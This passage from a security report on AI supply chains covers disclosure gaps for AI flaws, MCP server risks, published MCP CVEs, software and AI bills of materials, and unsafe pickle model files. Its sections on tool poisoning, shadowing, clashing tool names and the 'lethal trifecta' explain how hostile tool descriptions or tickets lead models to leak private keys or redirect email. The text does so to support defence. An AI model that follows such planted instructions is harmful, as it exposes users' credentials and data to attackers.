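Bounty payments do not explain the shortage of model records very well. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public reward information for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale as for conventional flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional ones of similar severity, and four paid less. No programme's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for a conventional one. Anthropic has also extended its bounty programme to attacks on its models' safeguards, but a researcher can be paid for a jailbreak without anyone publishing a CVE record. Eight other vendors, including OpenAI, sent people with AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel.

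Payments affect which components people examine. Because so many of the reports in Wang and colleagues' study came through huntr, projects outside its programme probably look safer than they are. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that wider use also attracts more attention. They found an average of 2.55 security reports for each base model on Hugging Face, compared with 1.69 for each model derived from one.

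Automated searches are likely to widen the gap between the number of flaws reported in components and in models, because language models are good at reading source code and open-source components provide a lot of it. Some participants at the CVE Program's forum had seen the number of incoming reports rise tenfold or more. Many of the reports were wrong, and a few false ones reach official databases. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, describes 55 CVE records from a single GitHub repository, 54 of which the security company JFrog identified as AI inventions. They still reached the US government's vulnerability database, and one had the maximum severity score of 10. False reports can therefore account for part of the rise in reported component flaws.

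### Comparing policies with reported incidents

Piao and colleagues compared the vendors' policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that journalists, users and researchers contribute to. The incidents occurred up to the end of 2024 and involved 47 of the vendors. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26%, and misinformation another 15%. The paper's introduction describes most incidents as concerning content safety, but these two categories total 41%. Just 5% of vendors accepted reports about content safety problems. Security attacks and lack of capability or robustness together accounted for 29% of incidents, and privacy breaches for 11%.

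The incident database is also skewed towards visible harm. A chatbot that insults a customer makes a good news story, and anyone can take a screenshot. A stolen database password may go unnoticed, or the company may fix the flaw quietly. The CVE catalogue is skewed towards discrete faults in code, so neither source can show the true balance between component flaws and model failures. The incidents are evidence that CVE records leave out much of the harm from AI, but many had no attacker, so they are weak evidence of how often people attack models.

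### How strong the selection effect would have to be

Maugeri counted about two supply-chain records for every adversarial one. If a component flaw were twice as likely as an attack on a model to be recorded, the two would actually be about equally common.

The acceptance rates in vendors' policies give a rough idea of whether that is plausible. Vendors accepted system-level flaws about 1.3 times as often as prompt injection. Correcting for this alone would reduce Maugeri's ratio from 2 to about 1.6, so component flaws would still outnumber attacks on models. Vendors accepted system-level flaws about 3.3 times as often as jailbreaks, and correcting for that instead would reduce the ratio to 0.6, making attacks on models more common. These figures are only illustrative, because a policy's wording doesn't give the probability that a real report becomes a record, and the calculation ignores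 every other step.

The two explanations are hard to separate using the catalogue alone. The component flaws are mostly real, and the developer discussions suggest that code would cause most of the reported problems even without CVE rules. But selection could account for the entire two-to-one lead, particularly if "attacks on models" includes jailbreaks. An operator can reasonably use the records to decide which components to patch, but should not treat a lack of records as evidence that its hosted model is safe.

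### Whether AI flaws need their own rules

Some researchers conclude that vendors should write separate disclosure rules for AI. AI systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's instructions, so an engineer may have no faulty line of code to correct. A fix can mean retraining the model or adding a filter, and the team that handles bug reports may not include anyone who can do that. With separate rules, researchers would also know in advance whether their findings qualify. Some vendors already have dedicated channels, severity scales and testing guides for AI flaws.

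The opposing view is that the outcome matters more than the mechanism. If an attacker can read other customers' data, the vendor should fix the flaw whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. Piao and colleagues think their results support this view, because vendors accepted AI flaws most consistently when they defined those flaws by the security goal at stake. The 82% of vendors without AI-specific rules may believe their existing policies are enough.

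The outcome test is the better way to decide whether to accept a report. Under this test, a vendor can't dismiss a data leak because the attacker typed ordinary English. But the test is less useful for harms outside conventional security, such as discriminatory answers, and it doesn't show who can make the repair, which still depends on the mechanism. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the model's provider or disclose which AI services they use, so that researchers can contact the right company.

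### Reports about third-party MCP servers

Tool servers make it even harder to find the right recipient for a report. OpenAI's policy covers flaws in its own products and the software it distributes, and does not mention MCP. If a volunteer publishes an MCP server and a customer connects it to an OpenAI model, a flaw in the server's code falls outside the policy's wording. Other vendors' policies may differ in scope. In Piao and colleagues' study, which followed policies until August 2025, the nine vendors most supportive of AI reports included plugins or programming interfaces in their scope three times.

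Suppose a researcher finds that Marlow Freight's database server lets one user read another's records. The model's provider did not write the server, and the maintainers of MCP have no authority over it. The volunteer who maintains it may have no disclosure policy, no budget and no experience of CVE records. The CVE Program has numbering organisations of last resort for such cases, but Daniel Larson of CISA told the program's forum that these organisations depend on suppliers to validate flaws, and that responsibility for abandoned projects and dependencies can be unclear. If the volunteer never answers, Marlow may have no public record from which to learn of the flaw, while the server keeps running with the password to its customer data.

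## How an MCP server brings outside code and text into an AI system

Marlow Freight connects the volunteer's database server to its assistant with a few lines in the host's configuration file. In a common format, and with an invented package name, they look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "database": {
      "command": "uvx",
      "args": ["shipments-db-server"],
      "env": { "DB_PASSWORD": "..." }
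    }
  }
}
```

At every step from this entry to the result of a tool call, Marlow relies on something that people outside the company wrote.

### From the registry entry to a running program

Marlow's developers first have to find the package, for instance in the public MCP registry, where the volunteer wrote its entry. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that the protocol requires no cryptographic proof of a server's identity. A client recognises a server only by its web address or its location on disk. The paper also cites reports from users who found poisoned tool descriptions in two other registries, Smithery and Glama.

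The command `uvx` downloads the package and all its dependencies from PyPI, then runs the package. Marlow therefore trusts the volunteer, the developers of those dependencies and anyone who can get into their PyPI accounts. A harmful dependency, even one unrelated to MCP, runs with the same permissions as the database server and can read the password that the configuration file supplies.

The host will run whatever program the configuration entry names, a design that some security researchers dispute. An attacker who can get a harmful command into the configuration file doesn't need a flaw in any server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the user the full, exact command and wait for approval. Dive, a desktop MCP host, did not ask for approval clearly enough. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel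 and Wang, 2026) describes how a crafted link could add a server to Dive's configuration or replace an existing one (CVE-2026-23523) until version 0.13.0 added stronger confirmation.

### From the tool definitions to the result

Once the host has added the server's tool definitions to the model's context, Marlow depends on the text the volunteer wrote in them as well as on the volunteer's code.

A tool's definition can include annotations, which let the server state, for example, whether the tool is read-only or destructive (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, 2026). The server's author writes these labels, and nothing in the protocol prevents a tool that deletes records from being labelled read-only. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) tells clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If Marlow's host skipped the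 confirmation step for every tool labelled read-only, the volunteer would in effect decide which actions need a person's approval.

The server also receives credentials. The database password lets the volunteer's program do anything the database account can do, regardless of which tools it advertises. If the account can delete rows, a server that advertises only a search tool can delete them too.

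Marlow gives the start-up's email server, which runs elsewhere, an OAuth access token with a set of permissions called scopes. If a server doesn't specify the scopes it needs, the Model Context Protocol's guidance is for the client to request every scope the server lists and let the user and the service that issues the token decide which to grant. A user who accepts the consent screen without reading it may give the start-up permission to delete mail when the assistant only needs to send it.

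When the dispatcher asks which customers a fault has affected, the model picks a tool and writes its inputs. These inputs can be dangerous because the model may already have read an attacker's text. *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* (Kennedy, 2026), an analysis for the security company Endor Labs, argues that server developers should check input from a model as strictly as input from a stranger.

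Finally, the server returns its result and the host adds it to the conversation. The specification advises clients to validate results before the model reads them. A server can publish an output format to check results against, but the check only confirms a result's structure. If the format includes a text field for delivery notes, a note containing instructions to the model will still pass the check.

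### Malicious servers, flawed servers and relayed data

An MCP server can expose Marlow to an attack in three ways:

| Exposure | Who supplies the attack | Can Marlow find it by inspecting the server? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious server | The publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account | Sometimes, if the code is available | Disconnecting the server |
| Legitimate server with a flaw | Anyone who can influence the server's inputs | Often, through code review or CVE records | A corrected version |
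| Legitimate server that relays hostile data | Anyone whose text the server returns | No | No update; the host has to limit what the model can do with the text |

The harm a malicious server can do depends largely on its transport. A STDIO server can read files and send them elsewhere as soon as it starts, even if the model never calls one of its tools. The publisher of an HTTP server can use only tool definitions, tool results and the data that the host sends, unless the client has a flaw.

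The ticketing server is the clearest example of relayed data. It is working correctly when it delivers a customer's hostile instructions, so its vendor has nothing to fix.

Many attacks combine a flaw in a server with data the server relays. Kennedy describes a flaw in the Framelink Figma server, a package with more than 600,000 downloads that lets coding assistants read files from the design program Figma (CVE-2025-53967). The server built a system command out of unchecked text. An attacker without access to the victim's network could put instructions in a design file or a comment, and an assistant that read them might call the server with an input that ran the attacker's command.

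### Tool poisoning

The term tool poisoning comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which demonstrated the attack on the code editor Cursor. Invariant Labs built a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read two private files and pass on their contents in an extra input field. One file held credentials for other MCP servers, and the other was a key for logging in to remote computers. Cursor's model followed the instructions and sent the contents of both files to the server. Cursor had asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog box did not show the full input, so the user could not see the key.

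In a second experiment, the researchers connected a trusted email server alongside the malicious one. This time they wrote in the adding tool's description that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. When the user asked the assistant to email a named recipient, the assistant sent the message to the attacker instead. Invariant Labs called this shadowing.

Shadowing works because a host usually gives the model every tool's description at once. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a poisoned description can change a model's behaviour even if the model never calls the tool it describes. At Marlow, a description from the volunteer's database server could make the assistant redirect the apologies it sends through the start-up's email server. The start-up's logs would show ordinary requests to send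 email.

Models also seem to follow instructions in tool descriptions far more readily than instructions in tool outputs. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) put the same harmful instructions in different places and tested ten open-weight models on 98 cases. In the five models whose developers advertised tool use as a main goal of training, the instructions succeeded 53.3% of the time in a tool's description and 6.7% of the time in its output. Nine of the ten models showed a difference in the same direction. This is plausible because descriptions are meant to guide tool use, and training a model to use tools well also teaches it to follow them.

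Syed and Yasaei simulated MCP instead of connecting real servers. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for the commercial model that Marlow rents. A 6.7% success rate is also not safe for text from strangers. If each hostile ticket independently had that chance of success, an attacker who submitted ten would have about an even chance that at least one worked.

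More capable models were often more susceptible to tool poisoning in MCPTox, an earlier benchmark that Syed and Yasaei cite. It contains 1,312 tool-poisoning cases based on 45 real MCP servers, and models refused the harmful instructions less than 3% of the time.

### Why code scanners miss these attacks

An ordinary code scanner would probably not flag Invariant Labs' adding tool. Scanners look for packages with known vulnerabilities, for dangerous functions, and for ways for outside input to reach those functions. The tool's code adds two numbers and returns the sum. The harmful part is English text in the function's documentation, which most scanners treat as a comment. The theft happens outside this code, when a model later reads the text and uses other tools to carry out its instructions.

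Searching for suspicious phrases helps only a little, because an attacker can word the same instruction in countless ways. The instruction can also sit outside the main description. Shen and colleagues note that each input field can have its own description, which the model also reads and the protocol doesn't check.

*Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* proposes a more promising method, which compares a tool's description with its code. A tool whose code only adds numbers should not have a description that mentions login keys. But Marlow can't make this comparison for the ticketing and email servers because the vendors keep the code. If a publisher changes a description after the review (a rug pull), the earlier result no longer applies.

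### Clashing tool names

Two servers can offer tools with the same name, because the Model Context Protocol requires names to be unique only within one server. It recommends that hosts tell duplicates apart, for example by adding a server identifier to each name. The identifier should not be the name that the server reports for itself, because another server can report the same one.

Adding identifiers is not enough if the host ignores them when it calls a tool. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) tested Cursor with two servers that each offered a tool for sending email. Cursor labeled the tools by server, and the model could choose between them. But Cursor always called the tool from the server listed first in the configuration file, whichever tool the model chose.

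The model can also choose the wrong tool. Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, connected five models to one legitimate server and one controlled by an attacker. The user's request was meant for the legitimate server's tool, which fetched and stored a dataset. The researchers varied the name, description and input format of the attacker's tool in twelve combinations.

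The attack was strongest when the attacker's tool matched the legitimate tool's name, stated task and accepted inputs. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 often called the attacker's tool. Claude Sonnet 5 more often responded with a request for clarification, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did some of both. A tool with a different name could still attract calls or make the model's choice uncertain if it had compatible inputs and an authoritative-sounding description. Offering several hostile tools at once made correct choices less likely.

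The experiment used a single task, so it can't show how often such mix-ups happen. But copying a public server's tool definition is easy, and the attacker did not have to break into anything. A model that asks for clarification is safer than one that guesses, but the dispatcher at Marlow would then have to know which of two identical names belongs to the start-up. Marlow's developers can avoid the problem by assigning their own identifier to each server and using it to route every call.

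### Private data, untrusted content and an outward channel

Some risks appear only when an operator combines tools. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the model collects the private data and sends it to the attacker.

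GitHub's official MCP server could read issues on public code repositories, where anyone can file one. It could also read the user's private repositories and open a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that exposed what the model had found in them.

At Marlow, the ticketing server supplies untrusted content, the database server supplies private data and the email server can send messages. A customer could use a ticket to ask the model to include other customers' addresses in its reply. Someone who reviewed each server separately might find nothing wrong. The email server has all three capabilities by itself, since the mailboxes are private, strangers can write to them and the assistant can send replies.

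The ways data can leave an AI system are easy to overlook. Data can leak inside a web address when a tool loads an image from that address or a user clicks a link to it.

Willison advises avoiding the combination completely, because nobody knows how to reliably stop a model from following hostile instructions. He is sceptical of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. But Marlow's assistant needs the combination to be useful, since answering a ticket means reading what the customer wrote, looking up shipments and sending an email. Removing one of the three capabilities also protects only against theft, since an attacker who wants to delete the customer records doesn't need a way to send data out.

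### What published MCP flaws look like

CVE records mostly cover only one of the three exposures, flaws in legitimate software. To identify these flaws, He and colleagues searched the catalogue for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" from January 2025 to February 2026. The search returned 119 records, and removing duplicates and unusable entries left 108. They dropped another 72 because "MCP" meant something else, as it often does in fields such as chip packaging and Linux drivers. Eight more mentioned the protocol only in passing, and four were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24.

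| Type of flaw | Servers | Clients | Development kits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Path traversal | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Remote code execution | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Other | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 5 | 24 |

Sixteen of the 24 flaws were command injection, remote code execution or path traversal. He et al. attribute 18 of the 24 to poor input checking, which fits the earlier finding that most flaws in language-model software are of familiar kinds.

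Clients and development kits account for more than half of the records. He and colleagues write that flaws in these two groups tend to involve things like authentication and configuration, but in their own list, eight of the 13 are command injection or code execution. Marlow's developers wrote their own host, so they could have made the same mistakes, and they also inherit any flaw in their development kit. The official TypeScript kit, for example, shipped without protection against a technique that lets a malicious web page reach an MCP server running on the visitor's computer (CVE-2025-66414). The flaw affected servers that used HTTP, and every project that had built such a server with the kit's defaults had to install the update.

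He and colleagues rate 14 of the 24 flaws critical and seven high, or 87.5% together. This figure is uncertain because it includes three critical ratings for flaws in mcp-server-git, an MCP server from Anthropic. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) and OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) rate the three flaws medium under version 4 of the CVSS scale. The Hacker News (2026) lists version 3 scores of 8.1 and 7.1 for two of them, both of which count as high. With the version 4 ratings, the share of critical and high flaws would fall to 18 of 24, or 75%.

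The sample is small and incomplete. He and colleagues published it in November 2026, but its records stop in February. They checked 30 of the records they had excluded and found no mistakes, yet at least three well-known flaws are missing: one in the Figma server, one in Anthropic's MCP Inspector (CVE-2025-49596) and one in mcp-remote (CVE-2025-6514). Only 17 of the 24 identifiers are from 2025, while TrendAI's broader category had 95 MCP records for that year. Most records give only the year of disclosure, so they can't show whether flaws became more frequent from month to month. He and colleagues describe the 24 records as an early snapshot and maintain a larger dataset online.

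### The flaws in mcp-server-git

Anthropic's mcp-server-git lets a model work with Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to their code. It is a reference server, meant partly as an example for other developers. In Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, the security company, which sells software for controlling AI agents, describes three flaws that its researchers found by reading the code:

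| Record | What the server failed to check | What an attacker could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | Where the tool `git_init` created a new repository | Turn any folder the server could reach into a repository, then read its files through Git | 2025.9.25, which removed the tool |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Whether inputs to two tools were really command-line options | Overwrite files | 2025.12.17 |
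| CVE-2025-68145 | Whether a call stayed inside the repository that the operator had chosen | Work on other repositories on the same machine | 2025.12.17 |

In CVE-2025-68145, the server had a `--repository` setting to confine it to one project, but it never compared the paths in tool calls with that setting. An administrator at Marlow who checked the configuration would have seen the restriction in place, even though it had no effect.

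An attacker could exploit all three flaws through prompt injection. A malicious README file, bug report or, in Marlow's case, customer ticket could lead the model to call the Git tools with harmful inputs. The attacker could get private files into the model's context, but would need a channel such as the email server to send them outside the company.

Cyata also ran code by combining mcp-server-git with a second tool that could write files, such as Anthropic's Filesystem server. Git can run commands specified in a repository's configuration file. The Git server could create a repository in a new place, and the Filesystem server could then write a harmful configuration there. Marlow has no Filesystem server, so this attack would work there only if another tool could write files, but the overwriting flaw needed no second server.

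According to He and colleagues, CVE-2025-68144 lets an attacker run shell commands, but the official record mentions only overwriting files. To fix the flaw, the server now rejects inputs that start with a dash, which Git would read as options, and checks that each input refers to a real version of the code, according to INCIBE.

Cyata reported the path problems to Anthropic on 24 June 2025. The next day Anthropic marked the report as informative, meaning it did not accept the problems as vulnerabilities. On 6 July Cyata sent a second report that covered the overwriting flaw and the code execution. Anthropic reopened the case later that month, accepted it in September, and obtained the CVE identifiers on 17 December, almost six months after the first report. For most of that time, an operator who relied on CVE records could not have known about the flaws.

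GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists a fourth flaw, in which the tool for adding files accepted paths outside the repository. Version 2026.1.14 fixed it, so installing the version that fixed the first three is no longer enough. Updating Anthropic's package doesn't repair code that developers copied from the reference server into their own projects, and a scanner that matches package names won't find those copies.

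### The flaw in mcp-remote

The mcp-remote flaw let a malicious server attack the computer that connected to it. The package exists because many hosts could once start only local servers. The host launches mcp-remote on the user's machine through STDIO, and mcp-remote passes messages to and from a remote server over HTTP.

JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains how a malicious server could exploit mcp-remote. When a remote server requires a login, it gives the client the address of its login page, which mcp-remote opened automatically so that the user could sign in. A malicious server could instead supply a crafted address with a command hidden inside it, which Windows would run. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had less control over what they did.

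Several components contributed to the failure. The official TypeScript development kit accepted the address from the server, mcp-remote passed it on without checking it, and a general-purpose npm package for opening links passed it to PowerShell, the Windows command interpreter. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 of mcp-remote are vulnerable, and its maintainer fixed the problem in version 0.1.16. The Model Context Protocol's guidance is now that clients should accept only ordinary web addresses and never open them through a command interpreter. Both rules are necessary because JFrog found that PowerShell would run a command embedded in an address that began with "http".

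Users who connected to a trustworthy server over unencrypted HTTP were also at risk, because an attacker on the same local network could intercept the traffic and send the harmful address. JFrog recommended installing the update or, failing that, connecting only to trusted servers over HTTPS.

The flaw has a severity score of 9.6. GCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) includes a CISA assessment that found no exploitation, but CISA logged it 24 minutes after the record appeared, so it can't show whether attackers exploited the flaw later.

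Marlow's own host connects to HTTP servers directly and doesn't need mcp-remote, but a developer who tried out servers in a desktop application in 2025 may well have installed it. The attack happened during login, before the model had seen a tool definition and before any approval dialog for a tool call could appear. If a developer connected to an unfamiliar server just to see which tools it offered, the server's owner could run commands on the developer's computer.

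## Listing components and checking models and packages

An operator can't patch or remove a component it doesn't know it has. When attackers compromise a package, as they did with the gateway library LiteLLM, somebody at Marlow Freight has to work out whether the company runs the affected version and on which machine. The seven components in Marlow's table are easy to remember, but they could install hundreds of other packages that nobody at Marlow chose.

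The list has to exist before a flaw is announced, because most flaws have been in released packages for years by then. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, studied 890 flaws in packages that language-model projects use and found a median of 56.2 months between the release of the first affected version and public disclosure. A package that matches no known vulnerability today may therefore match one next year, even if Marlow never changes it.

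### What a software bill of materials records

The current official baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US agency wrote with 17 partner organisations to replace American guidance from 2021. It asks for eight facts about each component:

- its name, version, producer and licence
- at least one identifier that a program can look up in a vulnerability database, such as `pkg:pypi/shipments-db-server@1.4.2`
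- a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) and the algorithm that produced it
- which other components it depends on

Nine more fields describe the list itself, including who made it, when, with which tool, and whether they worked from source code or from the finished program.

The 2021 guidance asked only for a product's direct dependencies. The new version asks for dependencies at every depth, so that customers can conclude that a newly reported flaw does not affect them if the flawed component isn't on the list. That conclusion is only safe if the list is complete, so the list's author must also mark missing information and state whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld. Each new release needs a new list.

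CISA also recommends treating copied code as a dependency. If Marlow's developers had copied part of Anthropic's Git server into their own host, they could list that code as a local copy of the project. A search for the original's flaws would then find the copy too.

SPDX and CycloneDX are widely used formats for bills of materials, and both can be read by people and programs. The guidance creates no legal duty, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a bill of materials in their technical documentation.

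### What an AI bill of materials adds

A name and version identify a package well enough for most purposes, but they say little about a model. Two models with identical architecture can behave differently because someone trained them on different data. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for AI systems, to be used together with the general ones. They comprise 50 elements in seven clusters, and these are the ones that matter most to an operator like Marlow:

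| Subject | Examples of what to record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights, producer, training methods, models it was derived from | Does this model descend from one with a known flaw? |
| Dataset | Origin, collection and labelling methods, sensitivity | Could an outsider have tampered with the data, and does it contain personal information? |
| Whole system | Components, data flows, external services | Where does a prompt go after a user types it? |
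| Security | Controls in place, links to vulnerability information | Where will news of a flaw appear? |

Marlow could fill in most of the model fields for its document-search model. It can't calculate a hash for the commercial model it rents because it never receives the file, and the guidance tells authors to mark such a value as unknown.

The elements are voluntary. A briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), contrasts them with parallel obligations in the EU AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects the list to change as the technology develops.

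Future component lists will probably include a field for how much a system can decide and do by itself. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered such a field and acknowledged that it could help people judge the damage from a compromise, but left it out. This is a serious omission for a company that connects a model to its email.

Software can produce an AI bill of materials automatically, but only from what the model's publisher has disclosed. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used an OWASP generator that reads a model's public Hugging Face page, including its description, licence and configuration, and puts the information in CycloneDX format. The researchers then checked that each file was readable and had the expected sections. This check can't detect a false statement about the training data. If the university group that made Marlow's document-search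 model never disclosed the earlier model they started from, the generated list probably won't include it.

### What an entry for an MCP server needs

The G7 elements cover data flows to external services but have no field for tool definitions. A standard entry for an MCP server would therefore omit the text the model reads and the actions it can take. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) proposes a "semantic" bill of materials that records each server's tool descriptions and input formats, which inputs are dangerous, which checks the server makes, and whether it keeps logs.

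It also labels each tool as a source, a sink or both. A source returns protected or untrusted content, such as the text of an email. A sink does something with consequences, such as sending a message. An operator should add the practical details of the connection: the permissions it grants, the data the server can reach, and the command that launches it. For Marlow's email server, with an invented supplier, a short entry might read:

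```yaml
name: Staff email server
kind: MCP server
producer: Mailwright Ltd
version: 3.2.0 (reported by the server)
hash: unknown (the code stays with the producer)
transport: Streamable HTTP
address: mcp.mailwright.example
launch command: none (remote server)
credential: OAuth token
permissions: [read mail, send mail]
data reached: all staff mailboxes
tools:
  - name: search_mail
    role: source
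    returns: text written by staff and by strangers
  - name: send_mail
    role: sink
    high-risk inputs: [to, cc, body, attachments]
    checks made by the server: none documented
    approval by a person: none
full tool definitions: saved with this entry
call log: the host records each tool's name and inputs
owner at Marlow: platform team
last checked: 2026-12-01
```

A list of installed packages would not include this server, since Marlow installs nothing to use it. The entry shows that strangers can send text to the model through one tool, and that the other tool will send mail to any address without a check. Marlow's developers can see the problem without reading any of the start-up's code.

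The entry for the volunteer's database server would include the launch command, `uvx shipments-db-server`, and where Marlow stores the password, but not the password itself. The command doesn't specify a version, so the program that runs may be newer than the one listed.

### Testing the semantic bill of materials

Hao and Tan tested their idea on three kinds of MCP server, which handled email, documents and cryptocurrency. They built each one twice, first with common mistakes and then with fixes. They looked for six weaknesses:

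| Weakness | Can a semantic bill of materials reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A tool's description contains a policy, such as "always send to" a certain address | Yes |
| A risky input, such as a recipient, accepts any value | Yes |
| The server does not check risky inputs | Yes |
| The server keeps no useful log of risky actions | Yes |
| Content from one tool ends up in another that sends it out | Only the possibility; proof needs a record of the calls |
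| Text inside an image controls a later tool call | Only the possibility; proof needs a record of the calls |

The test had 24 cases for the first four weaknesses, and the weakness was present in 12 of them. Neither a list of components alone nor a list with only the tools' input formats caught any of the 12. The semantic version caught all 12 but raised nine false alarms.

Package lists were bound to score zero because they don't contain the tool descriptions being checked. The semantic version caught all 12 weaknesses, but it also flagged nine of the 12 cases without one. Flagging every case would have caught the same weaknesses with only three more false alarms. The test supports recording the extra fields, but a person would still have to review most of what the automatic check flags.

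The fixes added an average of only 27 lines of code to each server, mainly lists of allowed recipients and destinations, checks on risky inputs, and better logs. Findings based on the semantic bill of materials fell from 27 to 16 across the three servers, and from seven to four for the email server. Findings from a separate analysis of the servers' code fell from 29 to zero, so many of the remaining 16 may be false alarms.

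Hao and Tan also calculate a risk score that separates what a server can do from how well its controls cover it:

*residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage)*

The email server's exposure stayed at 14 after the fixes because it still read and sent mail. Its control coverage rose from 0.25 to 0.70, so its residual risk fell from 10.5 to 4.2. The researchers chose the weights by hand, so the score is useful for comparing two versions of one server but not for deciding whether a server is safe.

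They also ran attacks against the servers using four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, and the attacks succeeded in 31.9% of 2,579 completed runs. They counted a success only when the record of tool calls linked the attack to a leak or an unauthorised action, regardless of the model's output about its own behaviour. Instructions hidden in images worked 38.7% of the time, malicious servers 34.5% and poisoned tool definitions 22.6%. The servers were deliberately weak and the models are old, so Marlow's rate could be very different.

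Fixing the servers did not always make attacks less successful. In a smaller test with 36 runs for each workflow, the success rate fell from 33.3% to zero for email and from 75% to 50% for cryptocurrency, but rose from 8.3% to 25% for documents. With so few runs, the increase could be due to chance. Even so, a shorter list of findings is poor evidence of safety unless someone also tests the running system.

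### Why loading a model file can run code

The document-search model is the only component that Marlow downloads as a model file. Many such files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, some of which can call functions. An attacker can therefore create a file that runs commands on the computer as soon as a program loads it.

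Pickle is the best-known problem, but Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, describe several other ways for a model to bring code with it:

| What the program loads | How code can run | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A PyTorch file in pickle format | Instructions in the file call functions | The setting `weights_only=True`, or a safer format |
| A joblib file | Joblib relies on pickle | Loading only files from trusted sources |
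| A Keras model | The saved model can contain code | Keeping `safe_mode` on |
| A model through Hugging Face's Transformers library | With `trust_remote_code=True`, the library runs code from the model's repository | Leaving the setting off, or reviewing the code first |

The most common safer format is safetensors. A safetensors file contains the names and dimensions of the model's weights, followed by their values. The loader copies the values into memory and doesn't execute any instructions from the file, such as function calls.

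The safetensors format protects only against code in the weights file. A repository can offer its weights as safetensors and still include a harmful program that `trust_remote_code=True` would run. The format also can't prevent a backdoor in the model's behaviour. Someone could train a document-search model to rank a particular page first whenever a query contains a certain word, and the weights would load without any warning.

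Scanners look for dangerous function calls in model files, and Hugging Face shows their results on models' pages. The scanners help, but attackers can hide the calls. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on pickle files that evade detection, as well as three previously unknown flaws that JFrog found in PickleScan, a scanner for such files. They also cite attacks that put the harmful content in a configuration file and leave the model file unchanged.

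A scanner also can't detect how a program will load the file. The same pickle file may be harmless when loaded with the restricted setting and dangerous without it. The warning appears on the model's web page, where a developer who copied the model's name from a tutorial may never see it.

### How widely developers use flagged models

Nguyen and colleagues, who also analysed developers' security discussions, measured how often this happens. They searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its database as of January 2026. They found 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories, and 3,757 of the models (22.1%) appeared at least once.

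Some references are harmless. The most referenced model, with 976 mentions, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The next classifies text as positive or negative, and has 594 references in 449 repositories and more than 655,000 downloads. Other people had adapted it into 24 new models, only four of which used safetensors. Most of the 24 had not been scanned, so a developer who picked one of those would have seen no warning.

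Because a file can name a model that the program never loads, the researchers examined code outside tests more closely. They identified 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its reported flaw, and found no effective safeguard in 553 of them. Of these, 272 used functions that they classed as having no safeguard against harmful pickle files, 261 omitted or disabled an available safeguard, and 20 loaded Keras or TensorFlow models unsafely. None of the recurring patterns in the code checked the model's hash or origin.

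The figure of 553 probably overstates the danger. The study counts a call to PyTorch's loading function as unsafe if it leaves out `weights_only`, but PyTorch has turned that restriction on by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Some of those programs would reject a harmful file if their users had updated PyTorch. Some of the models may also be harmless, because an automated scanner flagged them. The researchers did not run the programs or look for victims.

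The count of references, however, is probably too low, because the search covered only public code and missed programs that assemble a model's name while running. The results show most clearly that developers rarely add their own protection and rely on the library's defaults. Marlow's developers can easily do better by choosing a safetensors version of the document-search model and leaving `trust_remote_code` off.

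### Vulnerable packages in language-model projects

The tools for checking packages are better than those for checking models. Programs such as pip-audit compare a project's dependencies with lists of known flaws, and GitHub can warn developers about them automatically. Many projects still depend on versions with published vulnerabilities.

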